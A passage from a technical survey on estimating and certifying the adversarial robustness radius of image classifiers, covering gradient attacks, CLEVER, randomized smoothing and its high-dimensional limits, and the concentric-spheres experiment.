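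Le and Cao also checked whether the seeds that do best on one set of images also do best on another. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' shares on one half with their shares on the other. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every ε, so the differences between the networks are not due to the choice of images. For the Mars pictures, it was between 0.31 and 0.83, so picking the best seed from one set of images would be much less reliable.

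These are preliminary results for ten seeds and one architecture. The shares are lower bounds on adversarial accuracy, because an image counts as a failure if the verifier times out. Some of the variation between seeds could therefore come from how easy the networks are to verify rather than from their radii. In experiments by Tjeng's group, training alone changed the number of undecided units in the same architecture by a factor of more than four.

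## CIFAR-10 classifiers: gradient estimates and upper bounds from attacks

Complete verifiers work on small MNIST classifiers, and on larger networks only if training has made them easy to verify. For most CIFAR-10 classifiers, researchers instead estimate the radius from the gradient of the scores at the sample, or run an attack and measure the distance from the sample to any adversarial example it finds. Both methods take much less computation than a proof, but their results can be far from the true radius.

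### The first-order estimate

Yu and colleagues use a first-order estimate of the radius to measure how altered weights affect a network. For each wrong class j, they divide the gap between the scores by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. The estimate is the smallest of these values:

min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x₀) − F_j(x₀)) / ‖∇F_y(x₀) − ∇F_j(x₀)‖*.

If the network misclassifies x₀, the estimate is zero. The estimate uses the formula for linear classifiers, applied to the linear functions that match the network's scores at x₀. Under L∞, the denominator sums the absolute differences over all pixels and colours.

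The estimate is exact for linear classifiers. It is also exact for a ReLU network if the ball of the estimated radius around the sample lies inside the sample's linear region. Few images meet this condition in ordinary networks, at most about 1% in the experiments by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein described above.

At the sample (0, 0) of the two-neuron network, the estimate is 3 in every norm, twice the true L∞ radius. The estimate is never too small for samples of class A in that network, because their margin, 4 − P − 2Q, is concave in the input. The margin therefore never rises above its linear extrapolation and reaches zero at or before the estimated distance. For samples of class B, the margin, P + 2Q − 4, is convex, so the estimate is never too large. At the point (−1.5, 3.5), for example, only Q is active and the margin is 4. Under L∞ the margin can fall at a rate of 4, which gives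 an estimate of 1. But after a distance of 0.5 on the steepest path, P switches on and the rate drops to 3, so the true radius is 7/6 ≈ 1.17. The margin of a deep network is usually neither concave nor convex, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

The estimate fails where the scores are flat. At (−2, −2), the margin is 4, but neither unit is active, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite. The decision boundary is 1.5 away under L∞, at (−3.5, −0.5). Training that flattens the scores around the samples can therefore raise the estimate without moving the decision boundary.

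### How an attack gives an upper bound

A gradient attack starts at or near the sample, computes how the margin or the training loss depends on each pixel, takes a step that makes a wrong label more likely, and repeats this from the new point. If the network mislabels any point along the way, that point's distance from the sample is an upper bound on the robustness radius. Running the network on that point is enough to confirm the bound, regardless of how the attack found the point.

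Some attacks search within a fixed distance ε of the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves back to the nearest point within that distance whenever a step goes beyond it. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. These methods are suited to measuring adversarial accuracy, which only requires checking whether they can find an adversarial example within ε.

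Minimum-distance attacks search for the closest adversarial example to each image and return the distance to the closest one they find. DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, moves to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a penalty for keeping the correct label, and tries different weights. FAB also uses linear approximations, but it repeatedly pulls the point back towards the original image to shorten the distance.

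On the two-neuron network, DeepFool's first step under L∞ goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0), where the two scores tie. A slightly longer step changes the label, so the attack stops. This gives an upper bound on the robustness radius of just over 3, about twice the true value.

Bisection on ε can turn a fixed-ε attack into a minimum-distance attack, using the attack in place of the verifier. This gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius, because a failed attack does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples.

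### A gradient search that finds nothing

Suppose gradient descent on the margin starts at the sample (0, 0) of the two-neuron network and can search the L∞ ball of radius 2 around it. This radius exceeds the robustness radius, so the ball contains adversarial examples. The gradient at the sample is (−1, 0), so the search raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. Q stays off throughout, and the search ends at (2, 0) with a margin of 1, without finding an adversarial example.

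At the corner (−2, 2), however, P is 0 and Q is 3, so class A scores 4 and class B scores 6. Taking more or smaller steps would not help the search find this point, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere on the search's path.

Random starting points help because descent reaches (−2, 2) from every start where Q is active, and such starts make up 28% of the square. With ten random starts, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. In an image with thousands of coordinates, the useful starts may make up a far smaller share of the ball.

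### Two networks that the measures rank differently

Yu's group trained two standard image networks, VGG19 (19 layers with weights) and ResNet56 (56 layers with residual connections), on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. They measured adversarial accuracy with PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and computed the average first-order estimate under L∞.

| Network | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 | Average first-order estimate |
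|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 80% | 45% | 0.0770 |
| ResNet56 | 83% | 49% | 0.0194 |

ResNet56 has the higher adversarial accuracy, but its average estimate is only a quarter of VGG19's.

As the earlier four-sample example showed, an average and a share above a threshold can disagree even when every radius is known exactly. The first-order estimate makes this worse because a few images around which the scores are nearly flat can have huge estimates and dominate the average.

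The average also depends on which images the test set contains. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, point out that some inputs lie close to the boundary between classes even for a perfect classifier. A test set with many easy images therefore gives a larger average radius than one with many hard images. In their view, the difference between two classifiers' averages on the same images is still weak evidence if the set is biased towards easy or hard images. The smallest radius is even more sensitive to the choice of images, since it can depend on a single one.

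Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each radius by a number computed from the sample's loss. With two classes, this number equals the margin. For a linear classifier, the ratio is the same at every correctly classified sample, so the mix of easy and hard images no longer matters. But the ratio has a weakness, because multiplying all scores by 100 divides it by 100 while the labels and radii stay the same.

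The choice of images may also have affected the CIFAR-10 figures, which are hard to reconcile with each other. ResNet56's estimates have an overall average of 0.0194, but Yu's group also lists an average of 0.057 for 100 test images on which PGD failed. Suppose that the estimates were the true radii and that 49% of the images really had a radius of at least 0.031. The average radius of those images could then be at most 0.040, since a higher value would raise the overall average above 0.0194. Either the 100 images are not typical of the 49%, or the two averages come from different sets of images. VGG19's average estimate for images on which PGD failed is 0.078, so the two networks are much closer on such images than their overall averages suggest.

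PGD can miss adversarial examples, so 45% and 49% are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy for the tested images, and a stronger attack could reverse the four-point lead. The average estimate is not a bound, so neither column certifies robustness.

### Lower robustness at almost the same accuracy

Yu and colleagues then changed each weight in the two networks by at most 10%. They compared random changes with changes chosen to lower robustness while preserving accuracy.

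| Network | Change to the weights | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | None | 80% | 45% | 0.0770 |
| VGG19 | Random, up to 10% | 78% | 34% | – |
| VGG19 | Chosen, up to 10% | 77% | 8% | 0.0143 |
| ResNet56 | None | 83% | 49% | 0.0194 |
| ResNet56 | Random, up to 10% | 81% | 45.5% | – |
| ResNet56 | Chosen, up to 10% | 87% | 1% | 0.0044 |

Accuracy alone would not reveal the loss of robustness. The altered VGG19 loses three points of accuracy, about the same as after random changes, and the altered ResNet56 becomes more accurate. ResNet56 probably improves because training on adversarial examples usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the altered weights recover part of that accuracy while reducing robustness.

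The low figures are more reliable than the high ones. An adversarial accuracy of 8% means that, for each of the other 92% of images, the altered VGG19 either misclassifies the image or has a known adversarial example within 8/255 of it. A better attack could only lower this figure. The original network's 45% may be too high, so the true loss of robustness could be smaller than 37 points.

With changes of up to 2%, the chosen weights lowered VGG19's adversarial accuracy to 38%, barely below the 39% after random changes. Yu's group concludes that the network is approximately safe against changes this small, but that holds only for robustness averaged over many images. In a separate test, the group chose new weights for one image at a time, using 100 images on which PGD had failed at 8/255. Changes of up to 2% let PGD succeed on all 100, and the altered networks still classified every unmodified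 image correctly.

The first-order estimate can miss a loss of robustness too. Altering a small share of the weights in ten of ResNet56's weight matrices cut adversarial accuracy from 49% to 26%, but lowered the average estimate only from 0.0194 to 0.0193. With 20 altered matrices, accuracy was 18% and the estimate was 0.0187. On VGG19 the two measures fell roughly together, so agreement on one network doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

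Weight changes damaged deeper networks more, which fits the group's theorem that small weight changes can make robustness arbitrarily low in sufficiently deep networks. Chosen weight changes of up to 4% lowered VGG19's adversarial accuracy from 45% to 30%. In a version with 32 additional layers, it fell from 44% to 19%, although plain accuracy also dropped, from 76% to 71%. Width made little difference, as adversarial accuracy fell from 44% to 30% in a version 2.5 times as wide.

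All these figures come from the 2022 preprint, which uses PGD and one robust training method. In the 2023 conference version, Yu and colleagues report that robustness also decreases significantly across various robust training methods and attacks, so the effect is not specific to PGD.

### RobustBench

Adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attack was. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack so that their results are comparable. Its main CIFAR-10 table uses an L∞ radius of 8/255. For each network, it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which also accounts for other attacks. The maintainers invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific network, especially where AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high.

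The RobustBench leaderboard accepts networks with proven robustness but mostly covers those tested only by attacks. Its maintainers say they chose this focus because it is unclear which methods really improve robustness and which only make particular attacks fail.

Networks have improved considerably since those of Yu's group. Carlini's *Initial Query* uses a copy of the CIFAR-10 table, apparently from 2024, as input for a data-extraction task. The top network in the table has an adversarial accuracy of 71.07% and a plain accuracy of 93.27%, and the runner-up has 70.69% and 93.25%. Both used 50 million computer-generated images in training. The record has probably risen since then. Certified accuracies are much lower. The network with L∞-distance neurons described earlier reached 35.42% at the same radius. That figure and the 71.07% come from different networks, so the difference does not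 show how much the attacks miss.

AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents an attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on 54 of 60 robust CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1/46 as many forward passes. AutoAttack therefore overestimates adversarial accuracy for at least those 54 networks.

### The radius as a confidence score

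Some applications don't need an accurate radius. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses estimated radii to detect images that a network has probably misclassified. Images close to the decision boundary are more likely to be misclassified, so the method flags every image whose estimated radius is below a chosen threshold. Because the correct label is unknown when the network is in use, the radius here is the distance to the nearest change in the predicted label, which means that misclassified images also have a positive radius.

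On a ResNet18 network, the median estimated L∞ radius was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Training on adversarial examples raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.00049 but did not improve detection, because both groups moved away from the decision boundary. Yan and Weng therefore developed a training method that pushes correctly classified training images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it.

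They also designed a faster estimate, which needs only one gradient instead of one for each class. It changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Running the network once more a short way along this direction shows how fast each score gap is closing. Like the first-order estimate, it then extrapolates linearly, to find the distance at which the first gap would reach zero.

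The table compares this estimate with several attacks on CIFAR-10, using a network trained with their method. AUROC is the chance that a random correctly classified image scores higher than a random misclassified one. False alarms are the share of correctly classified images that the system flags when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of errors. The softmax score is the probability the network assigns to its predicted class.

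| Score | AUROC | False alarms | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.937 | 33.8% | 952 |
| Fast linear estimate | 0.957 | 16.2% | 825 |
| Bisection with a single-step attack | 0.959 | 13.7% | 60 |
| Bisection with PGD | 0.965 | 13.5% | 9 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 17.2% | 6 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 14.3% | 18 |

The fast estimate performs almost as well as attacks that take 45 to 140 times as long. Detection depends only on how the score ranks the images, so an estimate that is twice the true radius for every image works as well as the exact value, although the same error would make a certificate invalid. The advantage over softmax in false-alarm rate is uncertain because the softmax rate had a standard deviation of almost 20 percentage points over three runs.

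The radius did worse on ImageNet. Yan and Weng report that, for a ResNet50 trained with their method, the AUROC was 0.847 for the radius from bisection and 0.868 for softmax. The radius also had a higher false alarm rate, 53% compared with 47%. Even softmax on an ordinarily trained ResNet50 did better than the radius, with an AUROC of 0.864 and a false alarm rate of 46%.

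## ImageNet classifiers: estimating the radius by sampling

A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers. Such networks are too large for complete verifiers, but two methods based on random sampling can handle them. CLEVER estimates the network's radius by sampling gradients, but does not prove that the estimate is correct. Randomized smoothing proves a radius, up to a small stated chance of error, but for a different classifier built from the network.

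### CLEVER: extrapolating to the steepest slope

Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee requires the steepest slope of each score gap in a ball around the input. Sampled gradients usually miss this maximum, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by extrapolating from them.

CLEVER uses a theorem from extreme value theory. If the largest of many independent random draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Because the slopes of a ReLU network are bounded, CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the sampled maxima for one image and one wrong class, and uses its upper end as the estimate of the steepest slope.

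1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and the wrong class. Measure it in the dual norm and keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper end.
5. Divide the gap at the image by this number. The result is the CLEVER score, with a ceiling of 5.

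This takes 512,000 gradients. A score covering any change of label would require repeating the procedure for all 999 wrong classes, so on ImageNet Weng's group tested only three per image. The table gives the average L2 scores for 100 images and the average distance to the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner's attack found.

| Network | Runner-up: CLEVER | Attack | Random class: CLEVER | Attack | Least likely: CLEVER | Attack |
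|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.357 | 0.767 |
| MobileNet | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.837 |

Under L∞, the average score for the runner-up class was about 0.001, or a quarter of one brightness level, for all three networks. The best attack distances were 0.006 to 0.010.

The average scores are all below the attack distances, as they should be if they are lower bounds. But for Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the distance of a known adversarial example on 15% of images for the runner-up class and 25% for the least likely class. The score is not a lower bound in those cases, although Weng's group reports that the excess was fairly small. For the other two networks, the score exceeded that distance on at most 4% of images. On the remaining images, the score could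 still be too high to be a lower bound, because the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example.

Weng's group checked the fit with a standard statistical test, which rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for very few of the images. This good fit is weak support for the score, because a curve can match 500 observed maxima well and still have the wrong upper endpoint.

The choice of ball is another weakness. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so practically every sampled point is between 4.99 and 5 away from the image. The adversarial examples in the table are less than 1 away on average, and the procedure collects no gradients that close to the image.

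### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network to round each input up to the next of 255 levels. For example, a one-input network with margin 1 − 10x has radius 0.1 at x = 0. With the staircase, the label changes just above x = 25/255 ≈ 0.098, so the radius is almost the same. But the margin is now flat between jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER returns its highest possible score.

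CLEVER's theory does not cover this example, because a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them. In a large image, the ramps have to be extremely narrow. If they took up a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, about 30,000 of the 150,528 inputs would be on a ramp at any sampled point. The argument still works because the ramps can have any positive width.

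Goodfellow also points out that rounding turns every non-constant function on a computer into a step function. Sigmoid units, which flatten for large inputs, can have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network works and can therefore correct for a staircase. The correction runs the image through the staircase but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing gradients. They also note that CLEVER uses the raw scores, before any final function that could flatten out, and computes gradients by backpropagation instead of comparing outputs at nearby points.

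Weng and colleagues tested the correction on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 121 layers, using two transformations that hide gradients. For the runner-up class, the average L2 score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 when each colour value was cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, and they conclude that the transformations add no real robustness.

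The experiment shows that CLEVER can handle a masking layer that the user knows about and can bypass, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The reply gives no way to detect unknown masking and does not make the score a lower bound. The corrected score also applies to a network in which small changes pass through the transformation unaltered, but real bit reduction can enlarge a change. For example, raising a colour value from 31 to 32 raises the output from 0 to 32. The Inception-v3 results also support Goodfellow's general point, because the score was too high even on an ordinary network with no masking layer.

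The reply also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the slope at the image and an estimate of how fast the slope can change nearby. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average for the least likely class was 0.051, compared with 0.057 for the original score and 0.310 for an attack, so the extra information made little difference. The method does not apply to ReLU networks because their slopes jump at the edges of linear regions.

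### Randomized smoothing and its radius

Randomized smoothing, which does not use slopes, builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f, called the base classifier. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to return for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise added independently to every input, with standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier guarantees for this method, which gave smaller radii. Suppose f returns class A for the noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A > p_B. Then g returns A at every point closer to x in L2 distance than

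R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

With two classes, the proof finds the worst possible base classifier.

1. Fix a change δ. The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same bell-shaped distribution as those of x, shifted by δ.
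2. Among all base classifiers that return A for a share p_A of the copies of x, look for the one that returns A least often for the copies of x + δ. It should return A at the points that the shift makes least likely compared with before.
3. For Gaussian noise, this comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns A on the side away from δ.
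4. For this classifier, the share of A at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R because p_B = 1 − p_A.

In the numerical example, the share of A is at least 91% after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. The guarantee ends at a length of 1.16, where the worst-case share reaches 50%. With more classes, the proof uses a second linear boundary for the strongest competing class.

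The formula for R is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of each class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The difference between two such values can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the difference by 2/σ gives R. This bound comes from the added noise, so f needs no special structure and may even contain step functions.

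R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, because any change longer than R would change the smoothed label of some base classifier with the same probabilities. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, g gives the same labels as f and R is the exact robustness radius.

### The radius belongs to the smoothed classifier

For other base classifiers, R guarantees nothing about the radius of f. Suppose inputs are points on a line and the correct label is always 1, but f returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613. Then f is wrong at x = 0, so its robustness radius there is zero. With σ = 1, 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier correctly returns 1. It also returns 1 at every other point, because the interval never contains more than 46% of the noisy copies. Its radius is therefore infinite, but at x = 0 the formula certifies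 only Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.1. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the smoothed classifier never changes its label.

Smoothing can also do harm. If f is right only on a narrow interval, the noise outvotes it there and g is wrong.

The literature sometimes confuses the two radii. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) defines the robust radius for the trained network itself, then calls the certified radius from smoothing a tight lower bound on it. In the example on the line, the certified radius is 0.1 and the network's own radius is zero, so the certified radius is not always a lower bound. The paper's formal theorem correctly refers to the smoothed classifier.

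An ordinary ImageNet network can make a poor base classifier because it was trained without noisy images and may misclassify them. Noise with σ = 0.5 on 150,528 inputs has an L2 length of about 194, roughly 167 times the radius of 1.16 in the numerical example. Cohen's group shows a photograph of a hummingbird that is still easy to recognise at this noise level, and they trained the base network on noisy images to help it classify them correctly. A certificate for g applies only if users run g, which means classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking a vote.

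### From a sample of votes to a certificate

The probability p_A is itself unknown for a neural network, so Cohen's group estimates it in three steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often A occurs. From this count, compute a lower limit for p_A with a method that gives too high a limit at most 0.1% of the time.
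3. If the limit is above one half, use it as p_A, set p_B = 1 − p_A and return the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

Using separate samples prevents the choice of candidate from biasing the count. For any image, the chance that the procedure returns a radius within which the smoothed label changes is at most 0.1%. In a test of 500 images, the expected number of such errors is therefore at most 0.5.

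If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower limit on the probability of A is about 0.989 and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.145, slightly below the 1.16 for an exact probability of 0.99. If 990 of 1,000 copies get label A, the share is the same, but the certified radius is only about 0.99.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

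Predicting a label without a radius takes fewer copies. With σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, the program took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, gave the right label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. An attacker can make the program abstain often by using a change slightly shorter than R, which can bring the vote close to a tie even though the ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right label.

### Results on ImageNet

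Cohen's group used a ResNet-50 as the base network and tested it on 500 ImageNet images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. The table shows the share of images classified correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise level σ | Plain accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
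| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the ceiling of 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A summary table in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, which the ceiling rules out, but the detailed results list it under σ = 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. With 500 images, each percentage has a standard error of up to about 2 points.

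These results date from 2019, when no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images. The 1-Lipschitz network LipNeXt has a lower certified accuracy at radius 1 (22.4%, compared with 37% here), but it needs only one run per image and no random samples.

Much of the later work on smoothing looks for base classifiers that handle noise better. One approach uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests this on 250 ImageNet images at noise levels from 1 to 2, with a classifier that is right on 88.6% of clean images. Using five votes per prediction instead of one lowered accuracy on clean images but raised certified accuracy, because the correct class won a larger share on easy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on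 cases where the denoiser misjudges the noise. On MNIST, this gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% at radius 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network around each image with a linear approximation and uses it to compute the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and almost ten times faster certification. On CIFAR-10, the reported certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 3 is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. Such a large jump calls for caution, because a smoothing certificate needs a lower limit on the share of correct votes, and these radii are proven only if the approximation never overstates that share.

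These papers use different norms, noise levels and test images, which makes it hard to name a current record for ImageNet.

### Why the guarantee is so small under L∞

By the norm inequalities, an L2 radius guarantees an L∞ radius smaller by a factor of √n, which is 388 for these images. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 0.0013. This is a third of one grey level (1/255 ≈ 0.0039), so it does not cover a one-level change to every pixel. Only 12% of the images reach the largest L2 radius in the table, 3.0, which guarantees an L∞ radius of about 0.0077, just under two levels.

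The L∞ radius used for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Certifying the same radius for an ImageNet photograph in this way would require an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen's group suspected that some other noise distributions would suit other norms. For L∞, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gain is limited if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the inputs. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all inputs, much like the one for the line images above. Independent noise changes this sum by about σ√n. An attacker who changes every input by t in the same direction changes the sum by nt, so a t of a few times σ/√n is enough to overturn the vote. The shape of the noise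 distribution hardly matters, because the sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

Kumar and colleagues give an explicit limit for symmetric, continuous noise:

r∞ ≤ σ/(2√(2n)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 on ImageNet, the upper limit on the certified radius is 0.0091, or 2.3 grey levels. Gaussian noise gives a certified radius of 0.0030, or 0.76 grey levels, so another distribution with the same variance could increase the radius by at most a factor of 3. Uniform noise does much worse when the input dimension n is large, because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

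*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to every noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. A guarantee can hold for all base classifiers only if none of them can tell the noise from a shifted copy of itself too reliably. Under L∞ the shift can change every pixel by r, so its L2 length can reach √n·r. Such shifts can point in many perpendicular directions, and the noise must be large enough to hide all of them. For a fixed L∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the variance must therefore grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √n is almost optimal.

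By the theorem, a scheme that guarantees an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet whenever the winning class leads by at least 50 percentage points must have an average noise level of at least about 0.61 per input. Gaussian noise needs σ = 18 for the same guarantee. The proof establishes how the noise must grow with n, but at ImageNet's size its constants leave a gap of a factor of about 30 between the lower bound and the Gaussian noise level.

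*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds the same 1/√n limit for methods that use only the probability of the correct class under noise. Although *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) remarks that such results make smoothing look doomed for high-dimensional data, they limit only the radius that can be proved from vote shares for an arbitrary base classifier. A particular smoothed network may have a much larger L∞ radius, and a certificate that uses more information about its base network might prove it.

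The L∞ guarantee also does not have to shrink when the same picture has a higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling the height and width allows twice the noise, because averaging each block of four pixels halves it. The certified L2 radius therefore doubles. The number of inputs, n, quadruples, so √n doubles too. The L∞ guarantee is the L2 radius divided by √n, so it stays the same.

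## Two concentric spheres: how large the radius can be in high dimension

For photographs, nobody can say exactly where one true class ends and another begins, so it is hard to judge how large a classifier's robustness radius should be. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoid this problem by using artificial data. Half of their samples are random points on a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin, and the other half are random points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on. In the main experiments, the points have n = 500 coordinates.

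A classifier can solve this task perfectly by measuring a point's distance from the origin and switching labels at 1.15. Every sample then has an L2 radius of 0.15. No perfect classifier can have a larger average radius, because robust spheres of different classes cannot overlap. Each point x on the inner sphere has a counterpart 1.3x on the outer one, 0.3 away, so the radii of these two points add to at most 0.3.

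### No errors in 20 million samples

Gilmer's group trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million random points. The network then classified 20 million new points without error, so its error rate is very probably below 1 in 5 million.

The group still found errors with a gradient attack that rescales the point to its original length after every step, which keeps it on the same sphere and so preserves its true label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

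The 0.18 is not directly comparable with the perfect classifier's 0.15, because the attack searches only the data sphere, while a robust sphere also contains points off it. On the data sphere, the perfect classifier has no errors at any distance. The attack may also have missed errors closer than 0.18.

The same attack found no errors for networks trained in lower dimensions, with 10 to 90 coordinates, although that does not prove there are none. At n = 100, the average distance was about 0.7.

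A simpler network helps to explain how errors can be this rare and still exist. Its hidden units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. In suitably rotated coordinates z, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α_n z_n² = 1,

and it makes no errors exactly when every α_i lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors in 20 million samples. Yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). At a random point of the inner sphere, each z_i² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and values that are too high offset values that are too low. An attacker can shift the point towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too high.

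With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. But when training continued from a different perfect boundary, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall even as the worst case gets worse.

### How the error rate limits the distance

Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every classifier of this data. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

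Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the formula for randomized smoothing. For μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.104. The argument runs as follows.

1. Among all sets that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. This is the isoperimetric inequality. Errors are therefore farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap.
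2. The squares of a random point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n, a single coordinate is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n.
3. A cap that covers a share μ therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator.
4. Nearly all points lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator, so their average distance to the cap is about equal to that height.

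On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at height 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap reaches down to height 0.104. (The formula is an approximation for small μ. At μ = 50% it gives zero, although the true average distance to a misclassified hemisphere is about 0.4/√n.)

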